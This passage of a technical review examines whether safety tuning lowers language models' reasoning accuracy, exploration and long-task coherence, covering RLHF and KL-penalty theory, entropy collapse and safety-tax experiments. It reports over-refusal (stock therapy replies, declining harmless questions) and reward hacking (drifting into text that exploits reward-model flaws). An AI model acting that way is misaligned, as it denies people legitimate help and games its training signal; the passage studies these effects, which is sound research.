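# The trade-off between safety tuning and exploration or long-horizon coherence in language models

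## What safety tuning is and what it might cost

Safety tuning trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and stay within limits its developer has set. It comes after the model has learned to write, and usually happens alongside training for helpfulness, instruction following and mathematics. Since at least 2021, researchers have asked how it might harm a model's other abilities, and at first they worried about test scores. Critics now make three separate claims: that safety tuning lowers accuracy on reasoning problems, that it reduces exploration, and that it makes a model less able to keep pursuing a goal over long tasks. Some add that these effects are greater in larger models.

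One of these claims can be true while another is false. After safety tuning, a model could score as well as before on mathematics and still give the same answer ten times in a row. The claims are also easy to test badly, because a finished assistant differs from the raw model it came from in many ways besides safety.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and it does not reliably answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's base model GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. Everything that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

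Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. People or stronger models write example answers, and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for this step.

Preference tuning then moves the model toward answers that people, or another model, liked better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers rank several answers to one prompt. A second network, the reward model, trains on the rankings until it can predict which of two answers a labeler would choose. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

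$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model as SFT left it. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows when the new model puts far more probability on its answers than the old one did, and $\beta$ sets how much that hurts. Without such a penalty, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, a model can drift into gibberish that happens to exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

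Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Developers rely on it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

Current recipes combine these stages in different orders. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that went through SFT, RLVR and DPO. Its smaller version also had a final stage of training toward a published charter of values. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes eight stages, ending with RLHF.

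Safety data has no fixed place in post-training. The SFT mixture of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes it as one domain among many, next to coding and role-play. *Rufus-Air* sorts its SFT data into six categories, none of which is safety. Apertus has safety prompts in its DPO data, and its charter stage uses only safety prompts. The amounts can be small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data table from *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In that table, CoCoNot, a safety set that teaches a model when to decline, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million SFT examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of 150,000 preference pairs (about 1.5%).

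Olmo 3 also shows that the name of a training stage is a poor guide to safety. The model has an Instruct line for ordinary chat and a Think line for reasoning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests from two test sets to the 7-billion-parameter version (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) and counted unsafe final answers at each released stage.

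| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the safety gain occurs during SFT. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both lines, so a "preference-tuned" model is not necessarily "safety-tuned". Some Olmo variants go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, and the one trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, well above the base model. Latif and colleagues warn that the branches differ in data and objectives, so the figures cannot establish an effect of reasoning training. The same warning applies to any study that compares a base model with its "aligned" descendant and attributes the difference to alignment,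 because the comparison combines the effects of training to be helpful, to reason and to refuse.

### Accuracy

To show that safety tuning lowers reasoning accuracy, an experimenter needs to train two copies of one model for the same number of steps on the same amount of new data, with harmless examples replacing the safety examples for one copy. If the safety-tuned copy solves fewer problems over repeated runs, the safety content caused the difference. If both copies get worse by the same amount, the cause is further training of any kind. The experimenter also needs to count refusals separately from wrong answers. A model that declines a harmless chemistry question because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal) scores zero on that question without having become worse at chemistry.

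*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, comes fairly close to this design. Its developers retrained their SFT model without the safety data. The average safety score fell while most other skills stayed about the same, so they called safety orthogonal to the other skills. This is good evidence for one chat model at one stage of training, but it doesn't settle the question for reasoning models, in which a 2025 experiment found the loss now known as the safety tax.

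The charter stage of Apertus 1.5 also comes close to isolating the effect of safety tuning, since it consists of 117 training steps on value-laden safety prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, with chain-of-thought mode off, the score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.2% to 50.2%. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning suite, fell from 71.1% to 68.2%. The score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers, rose by ten points. Xu and colleagues describe the benchmarks outside chat and charter alignment as staying within a few points, which is fair, though a four-point drop on MATH-500 is large for two hours of training. There was no matching run on harmless prompts, so the safety content is only a possible cause of the drops.

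The same stage at first lowered the math performance of their 70-billion-parameter model so noticeably that they released the model without it. They later traced the drop to a tokenizer setting that differed between two training runs, and most scores held steady once they fixed it. If they had stopped at the first run, the drop would have looked like an alignment tax, the usual name for ability lost to alignment training.

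### Exploration

Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain. A language model can explore by sampling, and one way to see how much it does so is to ask it the same question ten times and compare the answers. Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices of next token are. When it is near zero, the model almost always picks the same token at a given point in the text. Researchers use the term "diversity collapse" when a model's answers to the same prompt become much more similar in meaning after post-training.

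Exploratory action within a task is different from entropy. An agent (a model that works step by step through tools) facing a failing program with three possible causes has to run a test whose outcome it cannot predict, then use the result to choose its next step. A model with almost no entropy might do this very well if it always checks the possible causes in turn, while a model with plenty of entropy might word its plan ten different ways and still edit the same wrong line each time.

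For sampling, the standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, and there are $N$ problems, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If model A solves every problem half the time, and model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% with one try per problem. With ten tries, A misses a problem only if all ten fail, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so its pass@10 is 99.9%. B's pass@10 is still 50% because it gets the same result on every try.

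Another hypothetical model, C, always solves the same 60% of the problems and never solves the others. C would rank first on any leaderboard that scores only first answers, and somebody who reads one answer and acts on it should prefer C. But A would work far better for a search program that can check candidate answers, and for further reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to reinforce. Training that turns A into C makes the model more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Whether that is a bad trade-off depends on whether a later step can pick the right answer out of ten.

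The exploration claim holds if a safety-tuned copy matches its control on the first try but falls behind as the number of tries, $k$, grows, or if it leaves more options untested as an agent and performs worse as a result. The claim fails if the two copies perform similarly as $k$ grows and as agents, or if the narrowing was complete before any safety data was introduced.

### Coherence over long tasks

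Long-horizon coherence is keeping to a goal, its constraints and earlier decisions over hundreds of steps or many hours. Testing the claim that safety tuning harms this coherence requires varying the length of the task. If the claim is right, the safety-tuned copy's success should fall faster as tasks get longer than its results on short tasks would suggest. A finding that short-task errors explain the whole difference would refute the claim.

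Small errors compound over long tasks, which is why comparing them with short tasks matters. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and cannot repair mistakes finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. At 98%, it finishes 13% of the time. Adding one needless refusal per hundred steps would therefore cut its success rate by almost two thirds, even if the agent kept track of its goal as well as before.

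Ordinary training choices can also cause damage that looks like lost coherence. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 54.8 at 262,144 tokens on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs. After SFT on sequences of 16,384 tokens, it scored 8.3, while its scores on short inputs did not change. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to the short training examples and added a round of SFT on long ones. Coherence requires more than finding facts in a long input, but an agent that cannot find them will forget its instructions, whatever its safety training.

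### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

Askell and colleagues (2021) made the first measurements, using mild interventions, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models a prompt of exemplary dialogues, or trained them to behave as if that prompt were present, a method called context distillation. Coding scores fell in small models but rose in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Scores on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell slightly at every size. Neither intervention was refusal training, and the researchers cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

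InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3 a few months later, was a stronger intervention and reduced performance more. After RLHF, it did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension sets (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a scene, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced the losses on every set and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, though DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, since it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores.

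The drop in reading scores was an alignment tax but hardly a safety tax, because refusal training did not cause it. During training, the labelers prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness, and the finished model mostly followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added harmlessness to the experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected separate preference data for helpfulness and harmlessness, using workers who tried to provoke harmful replies for the harmlessness data, and trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Small models performed worse after the training, a loss the researchers called severe "alignment taxes". The two largest models did better than their base models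 on test questions given without worked examples, and equally well on questions given with them. The researchers cautioned that nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from judgments on text unlike their own.

In the same project, safety data in particular made the models worse, an early case of this problem. At one stage, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user showed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well, and their data marked the worse of two replies but never showed what an excellent one would look like. Adding more helpfulness prompts to the training data partly solved the problem.

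Their evidence on breadth points the other way. They observed that reinforcement learning lowers entropy and worried about it, but their 52-billion-parameter coding model improved after RLHF at every $k$ they tried up to 100, with the best sampling settings chosen for each model. The gain was modest, and a good prompt on the coding model without RLHF did slightly better, but the result shows that lower entropy does not necessarily mean lower coverage.

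In the 2022 results, larger models lost less capability from safety tuning than smaller ones, the opposite of what critics now claim. However, the tests were mostly short questions and short programs, which could not have detected a loss of exploratory action or long-horizon coherence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to prove that a training objective narrows the range of a model's answers under stated assumptions, but not to determine how large the effect is in models people use.

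Controlled training experiments are the best way to show whether safety data in particular causes a decline in performance, because the experimenter can hold the rest of the recipe fixed. They cost least on small models, but Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that work on small models alone could mislead about large ones. Benchmark comparisons of released models cover large models, but data and objectives change together, as in the Olmo figures.

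Exploratory action and coherence can be observed only in agent tests. A poor result in these tests may come from the software around the model, or from an instruction to ask permission first, rather than from safety tuning. Deployed systems perform the longest tasks, with real consequences, but developers seldom release the same model without safety tuning for comparison. An incident can therefore show that a loss occurs in practice, but rarely why.

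## Why training toward approved answers should narrow a model, in theory

The objective in RLHF, a reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, so researchers can work out how varied a perfectly optimised model's answers would be. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) did this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and concluded that, under common settings, such a model would put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. If they are right, better optimisation will not prevent the narrowing in those settings.

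### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ and $R(y)$ for the reward. With $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty as before, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the two sums into one:

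$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities in the denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, $\zeta$, gives a proper probability distribution,

$$G(y) = \frac{1}{\zeta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

and the objective becomes $J(\pi) = \beta\log\zeta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $G$ itself. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times $\exp(R/\beta)$. GX-Chen and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work, including the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, so the target is the same whether or not the developer trains a reward model.

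Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first two are correct (reward 1) and the last is wrong (reward 0). With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of each correct answer is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015. The wrong answer is now unlikely, but the first correct answer is still exactly twice as likely as the second.

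For any two answers $\zeta$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model gives both answers equally often, only the exponential matters. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap makes it 2.7 times as likely. Reward models are imprecise, and one might score a reply 0.1 higher because it is longer. With a penalty as weak as $\beta = 0.001$, the trained model would then give the longer reply almost every time.

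*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that the policy cannot fully collapse. An exponential is always positive, so every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability. This is correct, but an answer with odds of one in $10^{43}$ will practically never appear in a sample.

If two answers get the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for any value of $\beta$. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Training therefore doesn't make an unusual but valid proof more likely relative to the standard one, even with a weaker penalty.

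When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ decides which answer wins. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case with a common answer worth 0.75 and a rare answer worth 1.0. Their log-probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95, so the common answer started out $e^{1.9}$, or 6.7, times likelier. The two become equally likely when the reward gap divided by $\beta$ equals the gap in log-probability:

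$$\beta = \frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05+5.95} \approx 0.132$$

The simulation matched the formula, with the preference switching as $\beta$ fell from 0.15 to 0.10. At 0.15 the formula makes the common answer about 1.3 times likelier, while at 0.10 it makes the better answer 1.8 times likelier. By 0.01 the better answer is some ten billion times likelier, and the common answer has effectively disappeared, even though it was three quarters as good. Unless they rescale the rewards, developers who want both answers have to keep $\beta$ fairly high and accept more bad answers.

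Despite the equal-reward result, optimal training with rewards of 1 and 0 cannot lower pass@k at any $k$. The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem, so no problem becomes harder. At $\beta = 0.1$, a problem that the model used to solve once in a thousand tries would come out right about 96% of the time. Perfect optimisation on verifiable rewards would therefore never produce the hypothetical model C, with its fixed 60% of problems. If RLVR does lower pass@k in practice, the cause must be that real training departs from this optimum. Graded rewards from a reward model are more dangerous, because a good answer can lose nearly all its probability to one that scores slightly higher.

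### How real training departs from the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran a simple test on a real model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Most runs learned to earn the full reward. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

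The formula does not predict this. Under it, equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio, so a model that began with a mild preference for 1 should have ended with the same preference, and no run should have settled on 2. Something in the training process must add to the narrowing.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a simplified learner that picks one outcome at a time and follows the gradient of its average reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average reward), then

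$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

An outcome that is sampled more often is reinforced more often, so its push is its advantage multiplied by its probability. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. Their pushes are 0.06 and 0.03. The more common answer pulls ahead even though both are equally good, and its lead makes the next pushes even more unequal. Sampling noise can decide which answer gets ahead early, which would account for the runs that settled on 2.

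Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable. That holds when training maximizes reward alone, though even then the drift slows as wrong answers become rare, because the advantages of the correct ones shrink toward zero. A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its starting value, which they acknowledge, but they say the penalty needs careful tuning. They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and scores each against the group's average. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy bonus.

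The theory so far applies to any reward, whether for refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent, for correct algebra or for a pleasant tone. It also helps explain a failure of safety tuning that Bai and colleagues saw in 2022, the stock reply recommending therapy. If a reward model scores that reply slightly above a thoughtful one for most prompts about sensitive topics, training with a weak penalty makes the model almost certain to give it. A reward model that preferred thoughtful replies would push the model just as strongly toward those.

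### The entropy law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tried to measure what a model loses as it narrows. They ran RLVR on mathematics and code tasks, without a KL penalty, using 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In every run, policy entropy fell steeply while accuracy rose, and then both levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

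When they plotted validation accuracy $R$ against entropy $H$, a simple curve fitted each run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$H$ is averaged over the training prompts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. With made-up values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy is 27% when $H$ is 0.5, 38% when $H$ is 0.1 and 40% when $H$ is zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, and $e^0 = 1$, so accuracy reaches its maximum of $b - a$ when entropy is zero, and further training cannot raise it.

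Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve on the 7-billion-parameter model.

They also worked out why entropy falls. The change in entropy at each step is approximately the negative of the covariance between how likely a token already was and how much the update raises its score. Entropy therefore falls when tokens the model already prefers receive above-average reward, and rises when rare tokens do. A competent model is usually right when it is confident, so the covariance stays positive and entropy keeps falling. A small fraction of tokens contributes disproportionately to this effect. At the first training step of one model, the average covariance was 0.003, but the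 top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

Cui and colleagues did not present the law as universal. They noted that entropy had followed different patterns in studies with other starting models, or with training data from outside the model's own samples. They also attributed the ceiling to entropy running out rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

Later work also found the early drop in entropy. *PAEC* (2026) compares four training methods, and all four lost entropy rapidly at the start, even though three were designed to preserve it. The performance ceiling also appears in longer runs, but its level depends on the training method. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), plain GRPO stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples as its entropy collapsed, while methods that preserved entropy kept improving and reached higher final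 performance.

There is less support for the idea that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an early dip, entropy hovered around that level, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems eventually rose above that of the ordinary run. The model could therefore reach that accuracy without a lasting loss of entropy. This does not contradict the fitted curve from Cui and colleagues, which they offered only for training without such interventions. The correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied widely by task. It was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and weak on most mathematics sets. Entropy is thus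 a poor guide to accuracy, but it remains a fair measure of variety, since Jin and colleagues confirmed that lower entropy goes with less varied answers.

The covariance account has gaps too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained models on coin-flip rewards unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Random rewards cannot correlate with a token's probability, so under the covariance formula entropy should have stayed constant. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it fell steadily under clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and rose without clipping. Accuracy often improved in the unclipped runs as entropy rose. In another run, on harder problems, the policy narrowed to low entropy and accuracy did not improve. They concluded that neither entropy nor accuracy reliably drives the other.

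Yu, Li and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*. They trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with six RLVR objectives each, keeping the data and the rest of the set-up fixed. Excluding failed runs, the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between checkpoints in 95.5% of cases. But the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero in the first quarter of training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. They used a single random seed, so the exact order of the methods could easily change, but a strong link between entropy and accuracy should have been visible despite that noise.

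They argue that total entropy mixes together things that ought to be kept apart. For a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong, the entropy of a model's full answers splits exactly into

$$H(Y) = H(\text{outcome}) + p_{\text{right}}\,H(Y\mid\text{right}) + p_{\text{wrong}}\,H(Y\mid\text{wrong})$$

Here $H(\text{outcome})$ is the uncertainty over whether the answer will be right. A model that stops making fifty different mistakes loses a lot of entropy without losing anything useful. Much of the early loss may be of this kind, since *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) traces the entropy drop in the first phase of training mainly to failed attempts. The loss that matters for exploration is the loss of variety among right answers, as when a model that knew both an algebraic and a geometric solution stops giving one of them. Yu and colleagues had a judge model sort correct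 solutions by strategy and found that the range of strategies had shrunk to some extent in every trained model they could assess. It is less clear how much this hurts performance, and they treat the link between keeping more strategies and solving more problems in 64 tries as exploratory.

The entropy law is a good description of what plain RLVR does to a model, but we can learn little about safety from it because Cui and colleagues rewarded only correct mathematics and code. Their results give slight support to critics who think larger models lose more. Preventing the entropy collapse raised the average mathematics score by up to 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters and up to 6.4 at 32 billion. But two sizes from one model family are weak evidence of a trend, and refusal training did not cause whatever loss the larger model had suffered.

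### Gradient interference

The KL-penalty formula applies separately to each prompt. A reward for declining harmful requests changes the best answers to those requests, and if the training set contains no algebra, the objective has no term for algebra. Safety tuning can then make a model worse at algebra only through the parameters that both skills share.

A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which a loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the gradient of the safety loss, $g_{\text{cap}}$ the gradient of a loss that measures some capability, and $\eta$ the step size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a first-order expansion to estimate what a safety step does to the capability:

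$$L_{\text{cap}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{safe}}) - L_{\text{cap}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{cap}}, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

In a two-parameter model with $g_{\text{cap}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (-3, 4)$, the inner product is $1 \times (-3) + 0 \times 4 = -3$, so a safety step raises the capability loss by $3\eta$. If $g_{\text{safe}}$ were $(3, 4)$, the capability loss would fall by $3\eta$. If it were $(0, 4)$, the capability loss would not change to first order. Projection methods produce this last case by removing the conflicting part of the safety gradient before each step.

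The algebra does not force the inner product to be negative. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a large conflict has to come from the content of the training data. Sun and colleagues list interference as one of several causes of the alignment tax, along with poor data, badly specified objectives, miscalibrated refusals, optimiser settings and sensitive benchmarks. The approximation also holds only for small steps. Over thousands of steps, the neglected terms can add up, and the gradients change direction.

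Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, derive the same expression from a setup closer to a controlled experiment. They compare a joint training step on safety and reasoning data with a step on the reasoning data alone, and define the safety tax as the difference in reasoning performance. To first order, there is no tax when the inner product is zero or positive.

Whether the two gradients conflict in practice is therefore an empirical question. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the gradients for capability and safety generally point in opposing directions in highly capable models, because capability comes from smoothing over broad patterns while safety depends on sharp exceptions to them. The paper supports this with only a short proof sketch, and counterexamples are easy to find. For example, learning to tell a question about killing a computer process from one about killing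 a person should improve both capability and safety.

Researchers have measured conflict between safety gradients and fine-tuning gradients, but in settings where conflict was likely. In *NeuronGuard* (2026), the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task opposed the safety gradient in a large fraction of steps. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports persistent opposition when 25% of the user's training data was harmful, which is expected because the harmful data trained the model to do what the safety gradient discouraged.

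Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, studied where in a model safety and capability conflict. They examined attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each head a conflict score that combined the angle between its safety and capability gradients with how much general accuracy depended on that head. They then ran the same safety training several times, changing only which heads it could update. The table gives average scores for general capability and safety.

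| Heads updated | Llama: capability / safety | Qwen: capability / safety | Mistral: capability / safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

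On Qwen, training on the same safety data lowered capability by 22 points when it changed the highest-conflict heads and by under 4 when it changed the lowest-conflict ones. The run that lost less capability was also safer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety requires a fixed loss of capability. Still, even training the lowest-conflict heads lost 3 to 5 points. Training a random quarter of the heads did nearly as well as training the lowest-conflict quarter, so changing less of the model accounted for much of the improvement.

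Some of the damage may come from a change in answering style rather than from interference between safety and reasoning. When Cai and colleagues updated every head in Qwen, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 91.0% to 24.2%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. GSM8K requires a written-out solution and MMLU requires only a letter, so a model that had picked up a different style of answering from the safety examples could show the same pattern. We can't tell whether this happened without a matching run on harmless data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

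### Narrow answers and long tasks

The KL formula and the entropy law describe how a model spreads its probability over answers, and the interference formula describes one step of training. None of them involves time, so predicting a loss of long-horizon coherence would require a further argument that a model with fewer ways to answer is also worse at keeping to a plan.

In some respects, the theory suggests that training could improve long-horizon coherence. The answer $y$ in the KL formula can be anything that receives a reward, including the whole record of a task with hundreds of steps. If the reward is for finishing the task within its constraints, training raises the probability of every record in which the model did so. Too much entropy also harms coherence. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that when a simple entropy bonus was too strong, the model began to produce disordered,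 incoherent text.

One finding could connect narrowing to trouble on long tasks. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to its correct and incorrect answers. Training with GRPO raised both and shrank the gap between them, and this overconfidence was worse in runs where entropy had collapsed further. An agent with this fault would have less warning that a step had gone wrong, and might build many later steps on the error. However, Jin and colleagues measured single answers, not agents.

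Low entropy could also make an agent keep retrying a failed command, but the agent usually sees the error message before it tries again. The message changes the prompt, and a model with very little entropy on each prompt can still respond quite differently to a new one.

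## Experiments that add safety training to reasoning models

By early 2025 researchers had several open reasoning models, most of which readily answered harmful requests. Several groups trained these models further on harmful requests paired with safe replies, then tested their reasoning again. Losses on the reasoning tests ranged from zero to 31 percentage points. Differences in how the groups wrote their safety data and how hard they trained on it probably explain most of the variation.

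### The safety-tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the largest loss and named the effect. Their main model was the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made from a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, by SFT on worked solutions with long chains of thought. Huang's team trained s1.1-32B for five epochs (complete passes through the data) on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies.

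The safety training used two kinds of reply. In DirectRefusal, a dataset made for the experiment, every reply opens with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then refuses. The other 1,000 examples came from SafeChain, a dataset whose replies reason at length about a harmful request before declining it.

The researchers measured accuracy on AIME24 (30 competition problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

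| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The DirectRefusal model's drop from 458 MATH-500 problems solved to 244 is too large to be due to chance. The SafeChain result is less clear. The average gives each test equal weight, so three AIME problems (12 solved before, 9 after) account for nearly half of the 7.1-point drop. The model also solved 14 fewer questions on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500. The MATH-500 drop is a little over two standard errors if the two runs count as independent samples, so there was probably a modest loss.

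Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B.

| Training | s1.1-32B: GPQA / harmful | DeepSeek32B: GPQA / harmful | LIMO32B: GPQA / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 58.6% / 60.4% | 55.6% / 50.7% | 49.5% / 29.5% |
| + DirectRefusal | 35.4% / 0.8% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 34.9% / 1.2% |
| + SafeChain | 51.5% / 30.8% | 54.6% / 42.1% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

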